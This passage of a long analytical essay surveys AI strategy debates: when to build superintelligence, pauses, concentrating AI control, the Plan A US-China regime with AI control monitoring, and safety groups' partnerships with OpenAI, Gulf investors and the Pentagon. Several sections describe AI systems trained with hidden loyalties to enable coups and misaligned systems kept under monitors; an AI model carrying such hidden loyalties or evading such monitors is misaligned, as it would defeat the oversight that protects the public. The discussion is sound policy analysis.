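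Hurrying to AGI and then pausing makes sense only if people can carry out the pause. Otherwise, the world accepts the downsides of hurrying without getting the extra safety research. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its lead, but he also says that any current lead is only a few months. Governments could impose a longer pause, but more could go wrong with it.

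Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The dispute is partly about whose interests count. When critics raised this in comments on the paper's forum version, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse a focus on existing people all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

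The risk worth accepting also depends on what kind of benefits AI brings. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the economic growth that AI could produce. The answer is 33% on one common assumption about how people value extra consumption, but 2% or less if they are more averse to risk, since people who are already well off gain little from consuming more. If AI also halved death rates, even the more risk-averse would accept about 25%. A high tolerance for risk therefore depends largely on medical progress, and anyone who doubts that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing should want to wait longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

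### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Carlsmith uses the same kind of reasoning to defend delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by enough. That means about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about whether civilisation survives, and about 1 percentage point for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. He thinks reductions of this size would be quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer.

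Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times Carlsmith's. A constant 2.5% rate implies that people live another 40 years on average, but it spreads deaths evenly, whereas most real deaths come late in life. Carlsmith suspects the figure is much too high, and for a short delay he seems to be right.

Because of this difference, Bostrom and Carlsmith could agree completely about AI and still disagree by decades about when to launch it. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, it gives about 11 years, although this is too long because the people alive now would be older by then and dying at a higher rate. If only the survival of civilisation counts, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the same calculation gives 29 years.

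Both calculations assume that the background dangers stay the same. Each year of waiting would do more harm if AI short of superintelligence makes biological weapons easier to build, and less if it leads to better medicine. Carlsmith's figures also assume an ideal pause that starts and stops when it should. A real one might concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and these harms would add to the 0.1 to 1 point.

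### Small failures and the doomed climber

A related argument for moving early is that weak systems fail in small ways, and people learn from the failures before stronger systems arrive. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is some evidence for this, since it helped change Amodei's mind about the need for extra time.

Failed tests can also be more informative than passed ones. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 20% risk fails twice as often as one with a 10% risk, so a single failure doubles the odds that the developer has the more dangerous system. A pass raises the odds of having the safer one by only an eighth.

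But developers can run tests like these before release, when a failure need not hurt anyone. The results are also worthless if nobody acts on them, as Bostrom himself says. Acting on them takes time, and faster progress leaves less time between a small failure and a system capable of a large one. If small failures are useful, developers should advance in small steps and spend time at each, but that usefulness is a poor reason to take the steps sooner.

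Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*), turn the value of small failures into an argument against safety measures. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, and will only let her fall from higher up, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones. They apply this to AI in four premises:

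1. A safety failure will happen sooner or later, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make the first failure likely to happen when AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this argument as a puzzle in which plausible reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, and they ask readers which premise is false.

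An optimist can deny that failure is certain if safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that all safety work depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas doing damage requires none. Even if safety kept pace on average, it would eventually lapse for a time, and the later the lapse, the more harm it would do. These are good reasons to doubt that safety measures can hold forever against systems of unlimited power, but they don't establish that failure is certain, since people might stop making AI more powerful.

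A better reply is that the first fall doesn't usually end the climb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one a million. If only the first failure counts, a safety measure that prevents the early one has to prevent the later one more than 99% of the time to be worth having. But developers may carry on after the early failure. Let *L* be the probability that the early failure leads people to prevent the later one, and *S* the probability that the safety measure prevents it. The expected number of deaths is

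10,000 + (1 − *L*) × 1,000,000

without the measure and (1 − *S*) × 1,000,000 with it, so the measure is better whenever *S* is greater than *L* minus one percentage point. If an early accident would head off the later one 30% of the time, a measure that does so 30% of the time is good enough. The climber argument works best when *L* is close to 100%.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection, using a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it means the first successful attack would be on a larger place. They reply that losing the village might prompt the town to protect itself, which amounts to saying that *L* is above zero. But in response to people who hope to learn from failures, they say that human institutions may be too slow to apply the lessons in time. If they are right about that, *L* is small,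 and even a modest safety measure is worth having.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument is stronger against measures that mainly let developers go further. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a realistic case in which selfish developers, even though they value their own lives, would accept a riskier launch than humanity should. A technique that makes the launch somewhat safer could therefore persuade them to go ahead. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, so it may become dangerous sooner. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff would differ from chalk, because the climber could grab one as she fell. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system is more like a handle.

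## Concentrating control of AI for a limited time

A developer can shut down its own misbehaving systems but not anyone else's. Some plans therefore put frontier AI under the control of very few people for a while. Defenders of these plans accept the concentration of power because they expect it to end racing, improve security and make a slowdown enforceable.

Alexander's Plan C depends on rival companies trusting each other enough to pause together. If one organisation ran their research, pausing would be an internal decision, and the organisation would have their whole joint lead. A merger might also improve security. Someone who wants to steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run the model on other hardware) can currently target the most careless company that has a model worth stealing. A merger would remove that option, provided the merged organisation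 was careful.

The argument about enforcement is mostly that fewer developers means fewer chances for one to go beyond what Carlsmith calls its safety range. If each developer independently had a 5% chance per year of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that none did in a given year would be about 60% with ten developers, 90% with two and 95% with one. This calculation favours the merger because it assumes that merging leaves the 5% unchanged. A monopoly might grow careless, and few outsiders would know enough to notice.

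Three designs differ mainly in whose hands they choose:

| Design | Who gains power | Who can check them | Intended exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national or allied project | The sponsoring government and the project's leaders | Courts, legislators and allies, if they have access | Least settled; presumably when the project has AI that it trusts |
| A coalition of democracies | Member governments and their AI and chip companies | Voters, courts and fellow members | Rivals accept the coalition's terms |
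| A joint US-China regime | Regulators in both countries | The other country, and a public that can see the research | Aligned AI takes over a few critical powers, around 2040 |

### A single project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, asks people to take more seriously the idea of merging frontier efforts into one secure, safe and transparent project. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, considers a national version and finds that even this would be hard to secure. If it used today's supply chains, the project might install Chinese back doors in its own data centres. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years.

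In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued tentatively against centralising. A merger would end racing among Western companies, but it might make China race harder. A government could protect one project better than several, but foreign spies would also try harder to get into it. They thought the clearest effect would be a harmful concentration of power.

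A single project could contain its own checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the probability of catastrophe at every stage of development. A geopolitics division would prepare for stolen weights, threats of military action and attempts to seize power from inside. But a division that reports to the project's director is a weak defence if the director tries to seize power, so somebody outside the project needs enough access to detect an attempt and the authority to intervene.

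### Why AI could make a coup easier

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to carry out orders, and sometimes these people refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

They describe three ways a coup could happen. A head of state or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody, and those systems could pass it on to the successors they help to build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems and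 on what past coups have needed.

A single project makes all of this easier. With several companies at the frontier, a model that secretly served one person would face rival models of similar ability, and some of the people controlling those models would have strong reasons to expose it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the joint US-China proposal, similarly argues that companies that can see each other's work have an incentive to report a competitor's dangerous practices, although all of them will be biased against rules for the whole industry. Merging the companies into one project would end the race between them, but it would also remove this incentive.

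The problem gets worse over time. If a project has kept the world safe for five years, even well-intentioned leaders may stay in control, because they can honestly say that handing it over would be risky, and they will be the best-informed people in the debate.

Defenders can answer that power would also be concentrated under the alternative. If a handful of companies reach superintelligence in a race, their chief executives may have similar opportunities and less public oversight. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against putting one president or director in charge than against limiting the number of developers.

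### A coalition that sets terms

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The resulting advantage might be temporary. While it lasted, the coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer other countries a share of the benefits if they supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

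This spreads control more widely than a single project does. Several governments would have to go along with any abuse, and each answers to voters and courts. People in other countries would not have this protection, and their governments would have to accept the terms or fall behind.

The exit is also unusual, because Amodei hoped that the democracies could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. That would end the rivalry but leave power concentrated. Someone who trusts democracies to lead indefinitely may accept this, but they would then have to defend the coalition's dominance as a permanent arrangement.

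The entente involves a second concession, because a coalition that scales quickly to get ahead also brings dangerous AI closer. A rival that expects to lose permanently may not wait for an offer. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* warns that such a state could decide that crippling the leader's AI projects is its safest remaining option.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

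In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy based on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that degrade training runs, and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

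MAIM requires no merged project and no world regulator. The states with the best spies and hackers gain the most, and nothing restrains them except one another. It has no built-in way to end either, and would have to last until somebody found a better arrangement.

The usual objection to MAIM is that it would be unstable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. A reply from the critic who posted *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* on a forum compares AI to a nuclear standoff in which the only warning is a panel of notoriously quarrelsome experts agreeing that somebody has launched, or might have. The reply was about a similar threat in the US-China proposal, but the objection is stronger against MAIM, which doesn't depend on inspectors inside the data centres. A state may attack a harmless project if it strikes early, or act too late if it waits for proof.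 Fear of attack also gives developers a reason to hide or scatter their hardware, which makes their rivals even more nervous.

MAIM was meant to work without a central authority. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* tries to repair it by adding one, an international organisation that controls computing resources.

### Plan A: how the joint regime would work

The most detailed design comes from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, has the subtitle *Plan A* and is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July, when one of its writers said that progress should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. (Alexander's list of plans uses the same name for a global pause. The scenario is more specific and allows a lot of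 progress.)

In the scenario, the first step is to halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029 and find the chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains a plan he helped to write, in which the two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for the largest data centres, which use as much power as a city. He expects them to find 98.5% of the chips and move them to sites that the other country can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

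In its next stage, the *Transparency Plan* would let companies keep their data centres but divide them into two types. Inference centres would run approved models for customers, and research centres would train new ones with American and Chinese auditors on site. Almost all code, experiments and AI reasoning from the research centres would be public, but the model weights would stay secret. Anybody could buy computing time at a research centre and run tests on an unfinished model.

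To protect the weights, a research centre could limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and a public database would store a copy of everything that left. Alexander says smuggling out a model this way would take decades. At full capacity, though, the connection could carry about 32 terabytes a year, so his estimate holds only if models are several hundred terabytes in size or a thief can use only a small part of the traffic.

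The third stage is controlled growth. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate. They prefer to gain capability from more computing power instead of better algorithms, because algorithms are hard to keep from secret projects. The *Transparency Plan* guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, compared with about 14% if researchers were sealed inside the data centres. The plan accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater worry than secret projects and expects outside experts to catch many of the regulators' mistakes.

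In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, with AI at about the level of the best human experts. Companies then set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The systems may be misaligned, so guards search people for storage devices, AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and human monitors handle the alarms. This method, which researchers call AI control, is supposed to get useful work out of such systems. It would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan forbids building one at this stage.

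Around 2040, once the governments are very confident that their systems are aligned, they hand AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders would still make policy, but AI would control things like nuclear weapons and could refuse to help with a coup. This is a strange way to end a concentration of power, because citizens would depend on the AI's good character, and voters might be unable to take the powers back if the researchers had misjudged it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved.

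The designers don't want an indefinite pause, however, because treaties collapse, hidden projects make progress, and better chips and algorithms gradually bring dangerous AI within reach of smaller groups. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years, or nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant. The co-author also sees a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is about to, although a competent Chinese project could probably divert only about 0.5% of the world's computing power.

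Kokotajlo would still accept about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if something like Plan A went ahead, because he thinks every alternative is worse. He and his colleagues put the chance of that happening at 5% to 20%.

### Who would hold power under Plan A

Plan A concentrates the power to forbid AI research, but its published algorithms would let more companies in more countries reach the frontier. Public training records would also make it much harder to hide an AI system's loyalties, which addresses one of the main worries about coups better than a closed national project could.

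The power to forbid is less well defined. In the scenario, each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators approve and American ones object, so the president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. In general, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

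*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally replace this kind of contest with a procedure. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add, would welcome something better, and thought that even this was an improvement on the present. It is plausibly an improvement in safety, but it does little for a small country with no clout. *Additional research for Plan A* notes another gap, saying the team is "especially uncertain about" America's domestic governance.

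Surveillance is the more serious worry. A government can spy through the same data centres that inspectors can monitor, and by the 2030s most work would pass through them. The plan lets some models run without storing what users type, but the critic calculates from the plan's limits that guaranteed privacy would cover at most 100,000 top chips' worth of computing, compared with 100 billion for unprotected uses. If both limits were reached, that would be one part in a million. The author replied that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share.

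The policy researcher Séb Krier argues more broadly that the plan hands the state "the very structures needed for deep repression and control", and that its checks are designed to catch countries that break the deal rather than governments that abuse it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that an American president can already commandeer AI companies or look inside their data centres, so monitoring mainly lets the public and foreign governments see what the US government could see anyway. This reply is fair for research but weaker for private conversations, because a government can abuse monitoring that is already in place more quickly, and with less chance of being noticed, than if it had to issue an order that a company could challenge in court.

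A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that privacy would survive at all. The commenter argues that for every plan that controls AI while spreading power, there is an otherwise identical plan that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and asks why they would choose to spread it. As stated, this argument is too strong, since it would also imply that no government ever accepts limits on itself. But it helps identify the parts of Plan A most likely to be dropped in negotiations. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to keep inspections, which protect them from each other, but neither needs to protect its own citizens' privacy for the deal to work.

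### The threat that holds the regime together

Under Plan A, the punishment for breaking the deal would be a negotiated form of sabotage called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend on messages from the United States in the same way. If the deal failed, each side could destroy the other's new hardware, or its own before the other could seize it. Both would then fall back on a smaller store of chips that preserved the balance from before the deal.

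They need it because the slowdown creates an overhang. In Davidson's calculation for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. A cheat might complete the burst before anyone confirmed the violation.

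Davidson is most worried that China wouldn't carry out the threat to destroy American data centres. Under nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because the enemy would strike back. China would have the same reason to hold back, because it would lose its own data centres. It would also fall further behind, since its computing power would drop from roughly half of America's to a tenth. Robots and chip factories could soon replace the data centres, so the two countries would have to destroy those too, which by then could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

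The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* fears the opposite, that a country might carry out the threat for unrelated reasons, perhaps because its economy depended less on AI or its president was unstable. Both fears could be justified, and a threat that leaders might misuse or fail to carry out when needed would be a poor basis for a decade of restraint.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI control of weapons years before the planned handover, when its alignment is still in question.

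Davidson also suggests freezing hardware growth at the start and letting algorithms improve slowly. More algorithms would leak to secret projects, and the AI doing the alignment work might be harder to understand. But governments could later reverse a freeze by building more data centres, while reversing a build-up would require persuading people to demolish some of the most valuable property on Earth. A freeze would also leave less spare computing power for anyone who broke the deal. Davidson supports the basic logic of Plan A and leans only slightly towards this version.

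## Working with partners whose aims conflict with safety

Plan A would need the cooperation of two governments, and safety is not the main aim of either. Smaller plans have the same difficulty, because a foundation, researcher or cautious company that wants to change how others build AI usually has to work with someone who has more power and different priorities.

The weaker side hopes to gain money, a vote, access to people and models, or information that outsiders never see. In return, it lends the stronger side its name, which makes that side look more responsible, and the time of its best people. It also loses some independence, because it is awkward to criticise a partner you are hoping to persuade.

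### The counterfactual test

People usually judge these bargains by asking what the partner would have done without them, and whether somebody worse would have taken their place. If the partner would have gone ahead anyway, joining adds little harm, and even a small improvement is worth having. (Some people would still refuse, as a matter of personal integrity.)

The test is easy to abuse. Whoever applies it often wants the job or the money, and even the worse candidate can use the excuse "if I don't, somebody worse will." Joining can also be useless for the same reason it is harmless. A partner that can easily replace you loses little if you leave, so it has little reason to listen while you stay. The case for joining is strongest when the partner would go ahead without you but would lose a lot if you left.

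### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder of work on global risks, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, founded in 2015. Under the agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work together with one other director. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money paid for.

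Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy also published the questions by which it would judge the partnership, something few organisations do. The first was whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which turned out to be hard to answer. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but adds that it is generally difficult to show what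 any one director changed. That may well be true, but it means outsiders cannot point to any result from the $30 million.

Karnofsky was one of four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018, so his seat let him influence decisions but not control them. He was still on the board when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and he left in 2021. Even a majority of seats might not have been enough for control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but had to take him back within five days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

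The grant's critics were more worried about what OpenAI gained. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so it must have been getting endorsement as a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy had hoped the partnership would instead lend legitimacy to work on AI risk, which was one of its reasons for getting close to a leading developer.

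The forum commenter agrees that OpenAI didn't need the money but draws the opposite conclusion. Altman's attitude, as the commenter remembers it, was that he would love to have Open Philanthropy on board, and "no worries if not". So the grant can't have done much to speed OpenAI up, and people who blame it for OpenAI's existence are mistaken. This argument defends the grant well against the charge of harm, but it also gives little reason to expect the grant to bring influence. A funder can't achieve much by threatening to withhold money the recipient doesn't need, and it can't easily take back an endorsement.

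Personal ties also complicated the partnership. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Ties like these help with getting information, but they make it harder to judge a partner impartially or to fall out with one.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

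In July 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, told staff in an internal memo, later leaked to WIRED, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him admitting that this would "enrich dictators". He called this a real downside, but thought it difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

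According to The American Bazaar, Amodei said Anthropic needed the capital to keep up with competitors, and wrote that he wished the company were not in this position. Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money. That September, it announced a $13 billion funding round whose investors included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

Accepting investment from a Gulf fund is in tension with Amodei's entente, in which democracies set the terms for powerful AI. The best defence is that the entente is about who holds the chips and the models, and a fund with a small stake and no vote receives profits but gets no control over Claude.

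The harm also looks limited when compared with what would happen if Anthropic refused the money. Gulf funds could invest in other AI companies, so their rulers would probably earn similar returns. The money mainly changes Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, so the case for taking it depends entirely on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer. Anyone who doubts that it does has no reason to accept the deal's downside.

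Open Philanthropy gained little influence over OpenAI because OpenAI could do without its money. Amodei justifies taking Gulf money by saying that Anthropic would struggle without it, and that kind of need gives an investor power. A fund with no board seat can still decline to join the next funding round, and a company that expects to need another round will consider that before criticising the fund's government or opposing chip sales to it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has softened any position for this reason, but such self-censorship would be hard to detect from outside.

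### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's work for the American military is a better test, because the partner eventually demanded something the company wouldn't give. Most of the known facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself would pick and attack targets.

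Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon was using it.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seemed to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

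Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that his many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while using the Act would imply that the country can't do without it.

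Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called that deal's safety measures "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though as the head of a rival company he is not a neutral judge.

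By the time Anthropic refused, the Pentagon was no longer offering the two written limits. If Anthropic had stayed, it would have had to accept the Pentagon's open-ended terms, and the only remaining protection would have been whatever Claude's training led it to refuse. A critic could say that the refusal removed the limits and protected nobody, since a substitute arrived the same day, but staying would not have kept the limits. The refusal also won Anthropic some support among its rivals' staff, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed court papers on its side.

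Two courts have now ruled on the dispute, under different laws and with opposite results. The D.C. Circuit issued the second ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by a vote of two to one.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 power over national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
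| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | The government denied it | The Pentagon provided it |
| Result | Strikes down the designation and the wider bans | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws, since a domestic company fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the courts also read the same events differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on the government's own behaviour. The official who wrote the four-page memo behind the designation called Anthropic a hostile party, then emailed the company the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

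Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. On this reasoning, a military customer can lose trust in a model because of the same safeguards that reassure its developer.

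Judge Neomi Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of the models that replaced Claude. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI of this kind, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

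The Pentagon's supporters think this distrust was reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a strong argument for changing suppliers. Anthropic had offered to help with such a change, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to make it. But the argument doesn't justify requiring a contractor to stop using Claude for non-military work.

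On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

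The refusal has so far cost Anthropic less than it might have. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but an injunction has blocked most of them since March. Parts of the government also returned to working with the company. In April, Anthropic offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. Senior White House officials also met with Amodei that month to discuss working together. Anthropic lost the argument over contract terms but kept its access to officials because it had something the government wanted.

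### Joining a frontier company

Individuals face the same choice on a smaller scale. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in the autumn of 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character and constitution. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published that November, explains his decision and discusses the case against it. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in the catastrophe.

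Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thinks the company probably does more good than harm. A frontier developer can study alarming behaviour in the most advanced models, share credible evidence of danger, and support regulation, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about today's AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison would have to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is very hard to estimate. Some might be in government or at universities, and others at OpenAI.

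Carlsmith doesn't think the decision depends on the company's overall record, since someone can do good work inside a harmful organisation. But he acknowledges that a new employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. It is therefore up to the employee to say what they will change. Carlsmith's own answer is open to question because he gives some weight to the argument that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case improving the instructions would help much less.

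In a footnote, Carlsmith says he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at great commercial cost. About three months after he joined, Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing to give way over two clauses in a contract, which is real evidence in its favour. But the refusal endangered its income from one customer and that customer's suppliers, not its place at the frontier. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race altogether, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

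Critics say that safety-minded staff mainly lend such companies credibility, which extends Hoffman's argument about the 2017 grant from money to people. Recruits, officials and journalists see that respected people work at the company and trust it more, whether or not those people ever change a decision. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously and tries to address it by stating exactly how far his endorsement goes. That works for people who read his explanation, but most people will hear only that someone known for worrying about AI now works at Anthropic.

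A reader commenting on the essay writes that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's views on the danger, yet those views don't appear to guide the company's official lobbying. If that is right, the staff are giving the company credibility without getting much influence in return. People could check this criticism, and Anthropic could answer it by publishing what it asks legislators for alongside what its employees believe.

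Carlsmith also negotiated some protection for his independence. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't write publicly as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith was less strict about money. Another reader objected that someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation goes badly. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real but accepted shares for now, partly so that he could give money away and partly for his family and his own freedom. An Anthropic employee replied that shares affect his own judgement much less than his friends at work, his status and the pleasure of being in the know. That is plausible but not reassuring, because an employee can refuse shares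 much more easily than they can avoid the influence of colleagues.

Concentration of talent is the problem that individual decisions handle worst. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, leaving fewer to advise governments or criticise the company from outside. He decided to join anyway because this particular job suited him. Every other candidate can give the same reason for joining, and one more hire never makes much difference.

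### What gives a junior partner influence

These cases are few, and they may make partnerships look worse than they are, because a director who quietly talks a company out of a bad decision leaves no court record. Still, the cases are fairly consistent.

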